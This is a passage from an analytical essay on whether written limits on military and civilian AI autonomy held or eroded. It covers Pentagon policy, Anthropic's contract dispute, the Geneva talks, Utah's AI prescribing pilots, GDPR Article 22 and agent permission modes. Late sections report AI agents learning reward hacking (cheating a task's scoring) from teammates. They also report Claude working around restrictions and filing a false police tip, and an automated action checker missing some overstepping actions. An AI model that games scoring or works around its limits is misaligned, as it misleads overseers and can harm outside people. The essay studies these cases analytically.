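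| Automated air defence | Loitering munitions | None published. One follows the other in time. | Armies wanted to destroy radars and reach distant targets. |
| Loitering munitions | Targeting software | None published. Maven began before the alleged attack in Libya. | Analysts had too much data, and commanders wanted more targets. |
| Maven's early uses | Maven in Iran | Likely, since it is the same programme, but the approval rules are secret. | Commanders wanted to strike many targets quickly. |
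| Any of these | Autonomous drones in Ukraine | None published. | Jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and soldiers are scarce. |

Missing citations do not refute Bode, who calls the present standard "not intentional", because officials would not write that they relied on an unspoken norm. But the theory then needs another test. One option is to compare countries with and without long experience of automated air defence, but this would be difficult because 89 countries operate air defence systems, including the leading developers of autonomous weapons.

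In Ukraine, the reasons people give suggest that the pressure of war has lowered the standard. A Ukrainian soldier told AI Frontiers that his side had to respond in kind to Russian violations, and the article reports that Ukraine had changed its drone training to treat more ambiguous targets as threats. This is a precedent of a sort, but it comes from the enemy's conduct in the same war rather than from earlier automated weapons such as Phalanx or Patriot. British and German leaders justified their bombing in 1940 in much the same way.

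Both armies now fly many drones on long fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed and let the pilot see and steer until impact. The cables limit the drones' range and can snag or break, so the armies' willingness to use them is some evidence that years of automation haven't made human control seem unimportant. But the armies may accept the cables only because pilots still aim better than the software, in which case human control will become harder to keep as the software improves.

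## What happened to written limits on military AI when they were tested

Nobody wrote down the standard that armies applied when they first let a gun fire by itself, so it is hard to prove that the standard has fallen. Written limits are easier to track, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. Under pressure, a limit may hold or become tighter, or officials may reinterpret it, narrow it, or drop it. Some limits have never come under pressure, so their survival is weak evidence that they would last.

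### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the phrase.

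Several duties make the standard somewhat more specific. The armed forces must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Operators need clear information about what it is doing and a way to switch its functions off. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

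The directive does not define "appropriate", or say how much the person must know about a target or how long before the attack they may make the judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for carrying this ambiguity over from 2012. Other governments use different words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" in British policy and "meaningful human control" in a statement by 42 states in September 2025.

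Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the American directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does. Michael Horowitz, who used to direct the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, prefers "judgment" to "loop" because "loop" implies continuous oversight, which even ordinary weapons lack. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, so the judgment that matters comes when a person authorises the attack. That argument is fair for shells, which land within minutes at a place someone chose, but it is less reassuring for a drone that searches for hours, and the term "judgment" covers both.

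The directive defines autonomous weapons precisely. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator picks the particular formation of tanks it attacks, but autonomous if the operator picks only a model of tank and the weapon finds one. By this test, the Russian drone that operators reportedly programmed to look for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia was autonomous.

### Ten years without a known review

Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the Defense Department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the revision, the Pentagon would not discuss reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The review may have discouraged developers from proposing autonomous weapons, or developers may have had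 none ready.

Some weapons may also have stayed just outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some fielded weapons could act fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy direct crews to use them that way. The Pentagon's directive allows this by exempting weapons without a mode in which they are "intended" to function autonomously. Commanders need new approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but the barrier is an instruction to the crew, not a technical limit in the weapon.

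An official told the Department of Defense's news service that the 2023 revision was "a clarification, not a major change", and Breaking Defense reported much the same. The revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a new working group, but it imposed no major new limits on development.

Yet one exemption from senior review grew. The 2012 version exempted supervised weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as the Phalanx naval gun does. The 2023 version added supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even if the attack is not sudden or massed. The strongest reason for the original exemption was that people might die while a crew waited for permission, a reason that does not apply to a boat with nobody aboard. Weapons under the new exemption may still target only equipment, but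 an attacking boat or aircraft may have a crew.

The directive's central wording stayed the same from 2012 to 2023, while the review it supports became slightly narrower. Officials published the change but described the whole revision as a clarification, which made the change easy to miss.

### An order to rewrite the directive

President Trump put the directive under more pressure on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, to account for "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". Public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the public cannot yet tell whether the directive still includes the phrase about human judgment.

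CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time and ties it to changing technology. Regular review can be sensible, since officials writing a rule in 2012 could not have anticipated the AI of 2026. To keep yearly changes from accumulating without scrutiny, officials could publish each version with a comparison to the first, and report how the weapons failed as well as what they can now do.

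Senator Ruben Gallego objected within a week. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would avoid weakening testing or commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning about friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces.

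The order's supporters can point to its text, which requires systems that people can monitor and correct and makes commanders accountable for their use. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" and says that an update to the directive was already expected, though he doubts that people will trust this White House to follow its own words. The privacy group EPIC calls the order's language on rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

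Later instructions put more weight on speed. In a memorandum of 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He added that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. Unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, which is a good reason for haste. But if officials do not also have to record the risks of approving a request, those who hesitate have more to explain than those who agree. The directive does little to offset this, since it already exempts many supervised systems for defending bases from senior review.

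The Pentagon is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants working by October 2027. Its planners wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). American officers' reluctance to leave attacks to software helped to end earlier programmes. Officers in a four-star command whose purpose is autonomous warfare will be less reluctant, and their careers will depend on the weapons.

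### Congress tries to say what "judgment" means

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put the directive's central phrase into law and explain it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and return it to manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

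These provisions would tighten the limit, since an investigator could check for a stop function or a target record more easily than for "appropriate" judgment. But they would be hard to apply to the drones that armies want most, which keep operating after jamming cuts the link to their operator. A commander would probably argue that setting the area and duration in advance counts as supervision. Unless the final law settles whether it does, the dispute over the meaning of "judgment" would become one over the meaning of "supervision".

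The Senate committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The House committee's version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association considered the Senate version's passage uncertain. The Pentagon's testing office would have to verify that the weapons work, but the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

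### Three companies and their customers

AI companies set limits of their own. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. The company then narrowed this limit by removing those words while keeping a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. It described the new policy as easier to read. Of the three companies' changes, this one came closest to passing unnoticed, and it became widely known because the news site The Intercept compared the versions. OpenAI explained that it wanted to permit work such as cybersecurity tools for the military. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

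Google dropped its limit more openly. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, it promised not to build weapons, or to build surveillance technology that broke international norms. In February 2025, it removed both promises from its AI principles, which now commit it to "appropriate human oversight". Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change in a post by arguing that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. They did not argue that the employees' objections to weapons work no longer applied.

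Anthropic's Pentagon contract barred the use of its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept any lawful use of their products. Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and the Pentagon rejected them on 27 February. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which cuts a firm off from defence work, and turned to other suppliers.

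The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to choose targets without people. That objection could weaken as the models improve. His argument about surveillance was instead that American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these into a picture of anyone's life. A use could therefore be lawful simply because legislators had not foreseen it.

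The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Voters can remove a president and courts can restrain one, but nobody elects a software supplier. An army also has reason to fear that a supplier might change or withdraw a tool during a war. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes further than the evidence, because a government can refuse to give a supplier a veto without wanting to do what the supplier forbids.

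But "any lawful use" offers little protection against autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 bans none of them and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Apart from the law of war, Anthropic's contract was therefore the main written limit keeping its model out of such weapons. That limit did not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, which left a large gap.

The courts have split over the designation. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but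 the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Both rulings concern the punishment, and neither decided whether the government may use AI for the purposes Anthropic had excluded. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues in his half of the article with Horowitz that Congress should have the authority to set such limits.

The June order settled part of the question in the government's favour while the litigation continued. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a military AI system without federal approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, a company could no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns.

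### One night in Geneva

For more than ten years, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In November 2026, its review conference considered a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Jurist reports that campaigners counted 98 states as supporting or open to a binding agreement. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

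Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed in closed meetings. Magnus Løvold belongs to an organisation that favours a treaty, but he records the successive drafts in enough detail to show what each side gave up:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to codify existing law |
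| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol |
| Later that night | The same, without the presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

A group of experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

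Each draft was only slightly weaker than the one before, as in a slippery slope, but the delegates did not concede out of habit. They had been there all week and knew exactly where they had started. Any state could veto an agreement, so it could be no stronger than the least willing state would accept, and the delegates who wanted a treaty kept conceding because they preferred a weak mandate to none. No treaty on autonomous weapons existed, so the conference failed to create a limit rather than eroding one.

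The majority could negotiate outside the convention, as governments frustrated with it did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel landmines. More than 150 countries joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably lack the countries that are furthest ahead in building them, though it could still affect what their allies will host or buy. If the majority waits instead, and Bode and Huelss are right that practice creates norms, two more years of fighting in Ukraine will do more to define acceptable control than the experts' drafts.

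### Who may launch nuclear weapons

Governments agree more readily about nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the unofficial talks beforehand, notes in *What happens when war gets automated?* that the position entered American law a few weeks later. The law is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate committee's bill would go further by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

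Countries have been less united since then. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority for a resolution urging nuclear powers to keep such systems under human control. The United States and Russia voted against it, passing up a chance to put the limit in a shared text. Both routinely resist UN instructions about their arsenals, so their votes do not show that either wants machines to launch missiles.

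After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, officials gave differing accounts of what they had agreed. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that, in China's account, AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

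Bessent's version would cover all military decisions, making it much broader than the 2024 pledge, but it would be a much weaker baseline. A person who glances at a list of targets is "involved", and without a text neither side can show that the other has violated the commitment. In 1945, Admiral Leahy could cite Roosevelt's promise not to use gas first because Roosevelt had made it publicly and in plain terms.

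The nuclear pledge has some of the features that helped other limits to last. It draws a simple line, and the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to heads of government, who have an obvious interest in keeping it. But a breach would be much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, because neither the United States nor China can inspect the software in the other's command bunkers. A government could break the pledge years before a war without anyone outside knowing.

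The 2024 commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons has not had a real test, because no government is known to have wanted to break it. The closest earlier test came in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system for retaliation, but the one they built, Perimeter, left the final step to a few officers in a deep bunker. This is encouraging, because Soviet leaders kept people in the decision despite a strong motive to remove them. But it is a single case, and they had good reason to distrust the computers of the time.

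Any pressure on these limits will probably fall on the steps before the decision to use nuclear weapons. A missile from a nearby submarine could leave a president ten minutes or less to respond. Software that judges whether an attack is real and proposes replies could then hold most of the real authority, even though the president would formally decide. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the American government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which includes these earlier steps. The Lima pledge and the Senate bill cover only the decision itself. The bill's drafters left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

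The broader promise has since lost some of its support. Biden's officials repeated it in a 2024 framework that listed forbidden uses of AI in national security. Trump's order of June 2026 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include that framework. The order does not mention nuclear weapons and nobody announced a decision about them, so only a reader who knew what the rescinded documents contained would see that one might have been made. A replacement policy or the order's classified annex may restore the ban, and the 2024 law remains.

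### Open decisions, with quieter changes underneath

| Limit | What put pressure on it | Outcome | How openly it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 | New technology, then the order of June 2026 | Wording held in 2023; result of the 2026 rewrite unclear | Openly |
| Senior review under the same directive | Armed forces' growing use of uncrewed vehicles | Slightly narrowed in 2023 | Published, but described as clarification |
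| OpenAI's ban on military use | Demand for government work | Narrowed in 2024 | Quietly, until a reporter noticed |
| Google's ban on weapons | Competition | Dropped in 2025 | Openly, with reasons |
| Anthropic's two limits | The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use | Held by the company, but no longer binding on the Pentagon | In public and in court |
| Human control of the nuclear decision | Little so far | Held, untested | No change |
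| Human in the loop for steps before that decision | Replacement of Biden's policies | Written ban apparently dropped | Through a general clause |

Most of the large changes were open decisions made under pressure. Google published its reasons, the Pentagon announced its demand, and Trump signed a public order. These decisions are better explained by limits becoming too burdensome to keep than by people gradually forgetting them, since none of the decisions depended on people being unaware of the original limits.

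The quiet changes were in exemptions, lists of prohibited uses and cross-references to other documents. They come closer to erosion as defined here, because the published explanations contained no assessment of whether they fit the purpose of the original limit. They were also smaller, with the possible exception of the nuclear framework. Anyone looking for erosion only in the headline rules would have missed all of them.

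There is little sign that one company's retreat served as a precedent for another's. Google did not cite OpenAI's decision to justify its own, and both companies faced the same market incentives. The retreats probably mattered because they widened the Pentagon's choice of suppliers. The Pentagon could cut off Anthropic because other capable suppliers would accept its terms, and the June order directs agencies to bring in models from several vendors quickly. A company that is alone in keeping a limit can therefore lose its contract without preventing the use it objected to.

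## Whether permission spreads between civilian uses of AI

Hospitals, lenders, software companies and schools buy AI from the same few suppliers, so a permission granted in one field could easily spread to the others. As with weapons, a permission counts as having spread if someone cited the first exception, copied its terms or reused anything funded under it. Civilian cases are easier to check than military ones because regulators usually publish their reasons.

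### From refills to first prescriptions in Utah

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had granted exceptions before it let Doctronic's chatbot renew prescriptions. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists two from 2024 and 2025, for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and for software that helps diagnose dental conditions. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page nevertheless calls refills the first clinical use it authorised, so even which clinical use came first is open to dispute.

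In the proposal that the Utah Department of Commerce attached to the signed agreement, Doctronic called refills an "ideal starting point" and predicted that its AI could handle a significant share of routine care. By October 2026, Utah had also authorised refills by another company, August AI, exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy from Expect Fitness, and first-time acne prescriptions from Nolla Health. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually operate without human review. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah asked for help with about 40 more proposals.

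ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's terms. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. Doctronic and Legion Health, which only renew prescriptions, had to start with physicians reviewing 250 cases in advance. If physicians find no serious mistakes in 100 independent cases, they can rule out only a serious-mistake rate above about 3 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for 250 cases.

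The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's general model for such pilots also sets a lower pass mark, requiring physicians to agree with the system at least 95 percent of the time before advance review ends, while Legion needed more than 98 percent. But the office says it requires more evidence when the risk is higher.

These numbers have two reasonable defences. First, physicians choosing among treatments have more ways to disagree than physicians saying yes or no to a refill. Second, Nolla's system can select only preapproved creams and gels for adults without severe acne, whereas Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, and renewing a blood thinner can do far more harm than starting an acne cream. "No new prescriptions" was therefore a clear limit but a poor measure of danger, and crossing it did not necessarily mean accepting more risk.

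#### What Utah's officials cited

The precedent that Utah's officials cited most explicitly was a set of pharmacy laws unrelated to AI. Most American states let pharmacists dispense an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Department of Commerce called these laws a "pre-existing precedent" for renewing prescriptions on limited information, so an exception for emergencies helped to justify one for routine requests.

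The officials noticed the gap. They wrote that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, that missing records matter most in chronic illness, and that the comparison was "not a complete defense" of the pilot. Their recommendation still relied on the comparison. Volokh warned that the qualifications attached to an earlier decision tend to disappear when people cite it. Here the officials kept the qualifications in the document, but these had little effect on its conclusion.

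The office created a separate category, "care pathway pilots", for the acne pilot rather than justifying it by the results of the refill pilots. It also made Nolla's restrictions a model. Any later proposal for new prescriptions must show similar fixed rules that confine it to low-risk treatment, so a precedent can pass on safeguards as well as permission.

Utah had only limited results when it expanded the programme. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and rated disagreements between physicians and the system as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. It also acknowledged that the office had no robust evidence of benefit. The state's slides add that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with one another. This comparison is more useful than an agreement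 rate alone, but it could mislead if every reviewer saw the system's recommendation first.

#### Utah's tighter rules, and its possible imitators

Utah also tightened the original pilot. Doctronic could at first leave full advance review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 for each group of medicines. If the groups match the nine or more drug classes in the agreement's list, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before every class leaves full advance review. The office removed two drugs, including flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had criticised. Its memorandum also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice.

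The medical board, which had learned of the first pilot from the news, now has a working group that comments on proposals before approval. In the newer pilots, the system must return to full human review after a severe injury or critical failure. That rule resembles the reversible steps in the earlier arithmetic, where a setback undoes progress instead of delaying it.

One change, however, lets exceptions last longer. The signed agreement with Doctronic allowed a single extension of up to 12 months, but the office now states that it may grant two, which raises the maximum length of an exception from two years to three.

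Other states could copy Utah's refill pilot, but there is little evidence that they have. The law firm Hooper Lundy suggests that the pilot may encourage other states, and lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware as having regulatory sandboxes, but those states created their sandboxes before the pilot. The idea of AI prescribing also predates it. In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in Congress that would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it.

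Federal inaction may do more to spread permission than states imitating one another. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah, although federal law restricts prescribing to licensed professionals. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive state rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Another state could take the FDA's inaction as permission without looking at Utah's results.

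### Automated decisions in European and British law

Outside medicine, the best-known limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which applies across many fields. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

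This limit itself spread by precedent, which shows that governments can copy restraint from one another as well as permission. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing judgments of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. The EU adopted a broader rule in 1995 and carried it into the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since a company can add an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. Courts have made that harder. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In both cases, the judges considered who had really made the decision,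 not just who had signed off on it, and their reinterpretation strengthened the limit.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. In 2021, a government taskforce recommended abolishing it, but most respondents to a consultation objected, and ministers dropped the idea. Parliament later loosened the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make most significant decisions entirely by machine, as long as they inform the people affected and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

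A job applicant rejected by software in Britain therefore has a right to human review afterwards, but usually no right to insist on human involvement from the start. How much protection people have lost depends on how many of them know they can object and have the time to do so. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what qualifies. A later minister could use that power to narrow the safeguards without changing the Act's main wording. The 2025 change itself was an open revision, since Parliament debated it and published the new rule.

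In November 2025, the European Commission proposed its own amendment to Article 22, which would let a company use the exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Regulators have so far read "necessary" more strictly, denying the exception to companies that have a workable and less intrusive alternative. The amendment can become law only once the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

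The Commission justified its proposal as a way to give companies legal certainty and did not cite the British reform as a reason. In December 2025, it also renewed its finding that British law protects personal data adequately, which kept data flowing freely between Britain and the EU. Britain thus avoided the penalty some critics had feared for loosening its rules, which might reassure a government considering a similar step. But the proposal and the British reform both responded to the complaint that data rules hold back business, so their timing does not show that one caused the other.

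Limits can also loosen in several fields at once. A single amendment to a general provision such as Article 22 can relax the rules for lenders, employers and insurers on the same day, without anyone having to cite an exception in banking to justify one in hiring.

### Users who stop approving each action

Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, often decide how much to delegate. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it edits files or runs most commands, but users can let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

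Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. This looks like a move from approving each action (human in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (human on the loop). These rates don't show whether users noticed the right things, since an interruption may correct a dangerous action or merely add a forgotten instruction.

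The data fit the theory that people extend permission after good experiences, but they fit other explanations too. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group. Experienced users may also have set up safer workspaces. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models alone did not drive the growth.

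A later step is more directly linked to earlier practice. In 2026, Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks those that seem dangerous, instead of asking the user for approval. The company said it did this because users were already approving 93 percent of permission requests and constant requests led them to pay less attention.

That reasoning is sound if the requests had already stopped protecting anyone, and a machine that reads every command may do better than a person who has stopped reading them out of boredom. But the checker missed 17 percent of a small set of real actions that overstepped an agent's instructions. Like Utah's officials, Anthropic compared the new arrangement with existing practice, which here included users switching off every check.

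Agents for everyday errands have gone through a similar change. When OpenAI released an agent called Operator in January 2025, it trained the system to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email. In September 2026, the company launched personal agents called Dots, which can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user connects. Fortune (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI has since opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, in competition with an agent from Meta.

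An agent that can buy something may still ask first, and the user still grants the permission by connecting an account. But an agent may now start a task that nobody requested that day. Competition explains this change at least as well as any precedent from programming tools. A programmer can also usually undo a mistake by restoring an old version of a file, whereas nobody can unsend an email, so a good record in programming is weak evidence about whether an agent should write to someone's employer.

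### Cheating that agents learned from one another

Evidence that one accepted act causes another is much stronger for machines than for institutions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six leading AI models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the plans and predictions in advance to prevent choosing a favourable analysis later. The agents could do a task properly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in its scoring, which researchers call reward hacking.

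Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The experiments that controlled what an agent saw support the conclusion that seeing others cheat led agents to cheat, though the network result alone could partly reflect neighbours facing similar conditions.

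Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. This makes it harder to interpret the results as precedent, which, as defined here, requires that someone accept the earlier act. Much of the effect must come from seeing the example, perhaps because it shows agents that the cheat exists and how to do it. A company that blocks one agent's cheat may therefore also need to hide it from the other agents.

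Regulators and hospitals differ from these agents in ways that matter for the result. The 20,000 agents came from only six models, so thousands of them shared the same dispositions. A language model also continues the text it is given, which makes a recent example unusually influential. An institution has members with conflicting interests, some of whom gain by objecting. Utah's medical board, for example, lost its first argument but won a role in later decisions. The agents were also breaking a rule, whereas an official who approves a pilot is openly using a legal power.

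The experiments avoid some weaknesses of the human studies of gradual wrongdoing, but they test imitation more than slow escalation. Their main relevance to institutions is indirect. If a company lets agents supervise or learn from one another, the whole group could stop following a limit on their behaviour within hours, without any manager approving an exception.

### Schools and a laboratory that pulled back

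In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (Education Week, 2026) reports that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

Both districts had changed course before. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 but lifted the restriction four months later, when its chancellor, David Banks, wrote that the first reaction had overlooked the technology's potential. Los Angeles also blocked ChatGPT early on, then launched its own chatbot for students in March 2024 and switched it off within months after the supplier ran into financial trouble. Both districts have since restored a limit, despite three years of growing AI use at home and at work. Districts can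 do this more easily than most institutions because they control their own classrooms and devices, though not what students do at home.

The reversal did not rest on strong evidence. A Stanford review, described in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026), found that only 52 of 1,686 studies could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did their work, but neither use helped consistently. The bans may therefore prevent some useful teaching. But they also protect the practice that essays are assigned to provide, which students lose when they delegate the writing. Better AI does not weaken that argument for a ban, though it might weaken one based on medical errors.

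Anthropic tightened a limit after Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company disclosed these actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one version submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but, according to Fortune, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

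Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, yet it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. As with the Patriot shootings in 2003, visible accidents led an organisation to take back authority it had already delegated. But the suspension applied to tests, where the drawback for the company was less realistic results, and the agents that customers pay for kept their internet access. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if tightening a limit meant losing sales.

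### Which changes had a precedent

| Change | Direction | Did an earlier exception serve as grounds? |
|---|---|---|
| AI refills in Utah | Looser | Yes, emergency refills by pharmacists |
| AI acne prescriptions in Utah | Looser | Same office and similar staged review, but no stated reliance on the refill results |
| Doctronic's review and drug list | Tighter | No. Clinicians raised specific risks |
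| SCHUFA ruling on credit scores | Tighter | No. The court closed a gap in Article 22 |
| British law on automated decisions | Looser | None known from another field |
| Proposed change to Article 22 | Looser, if adopted | None known. The Commission cited legal certainty |
| Auto mode for programming agents | Looser | Yes, users' habit of approving requests |
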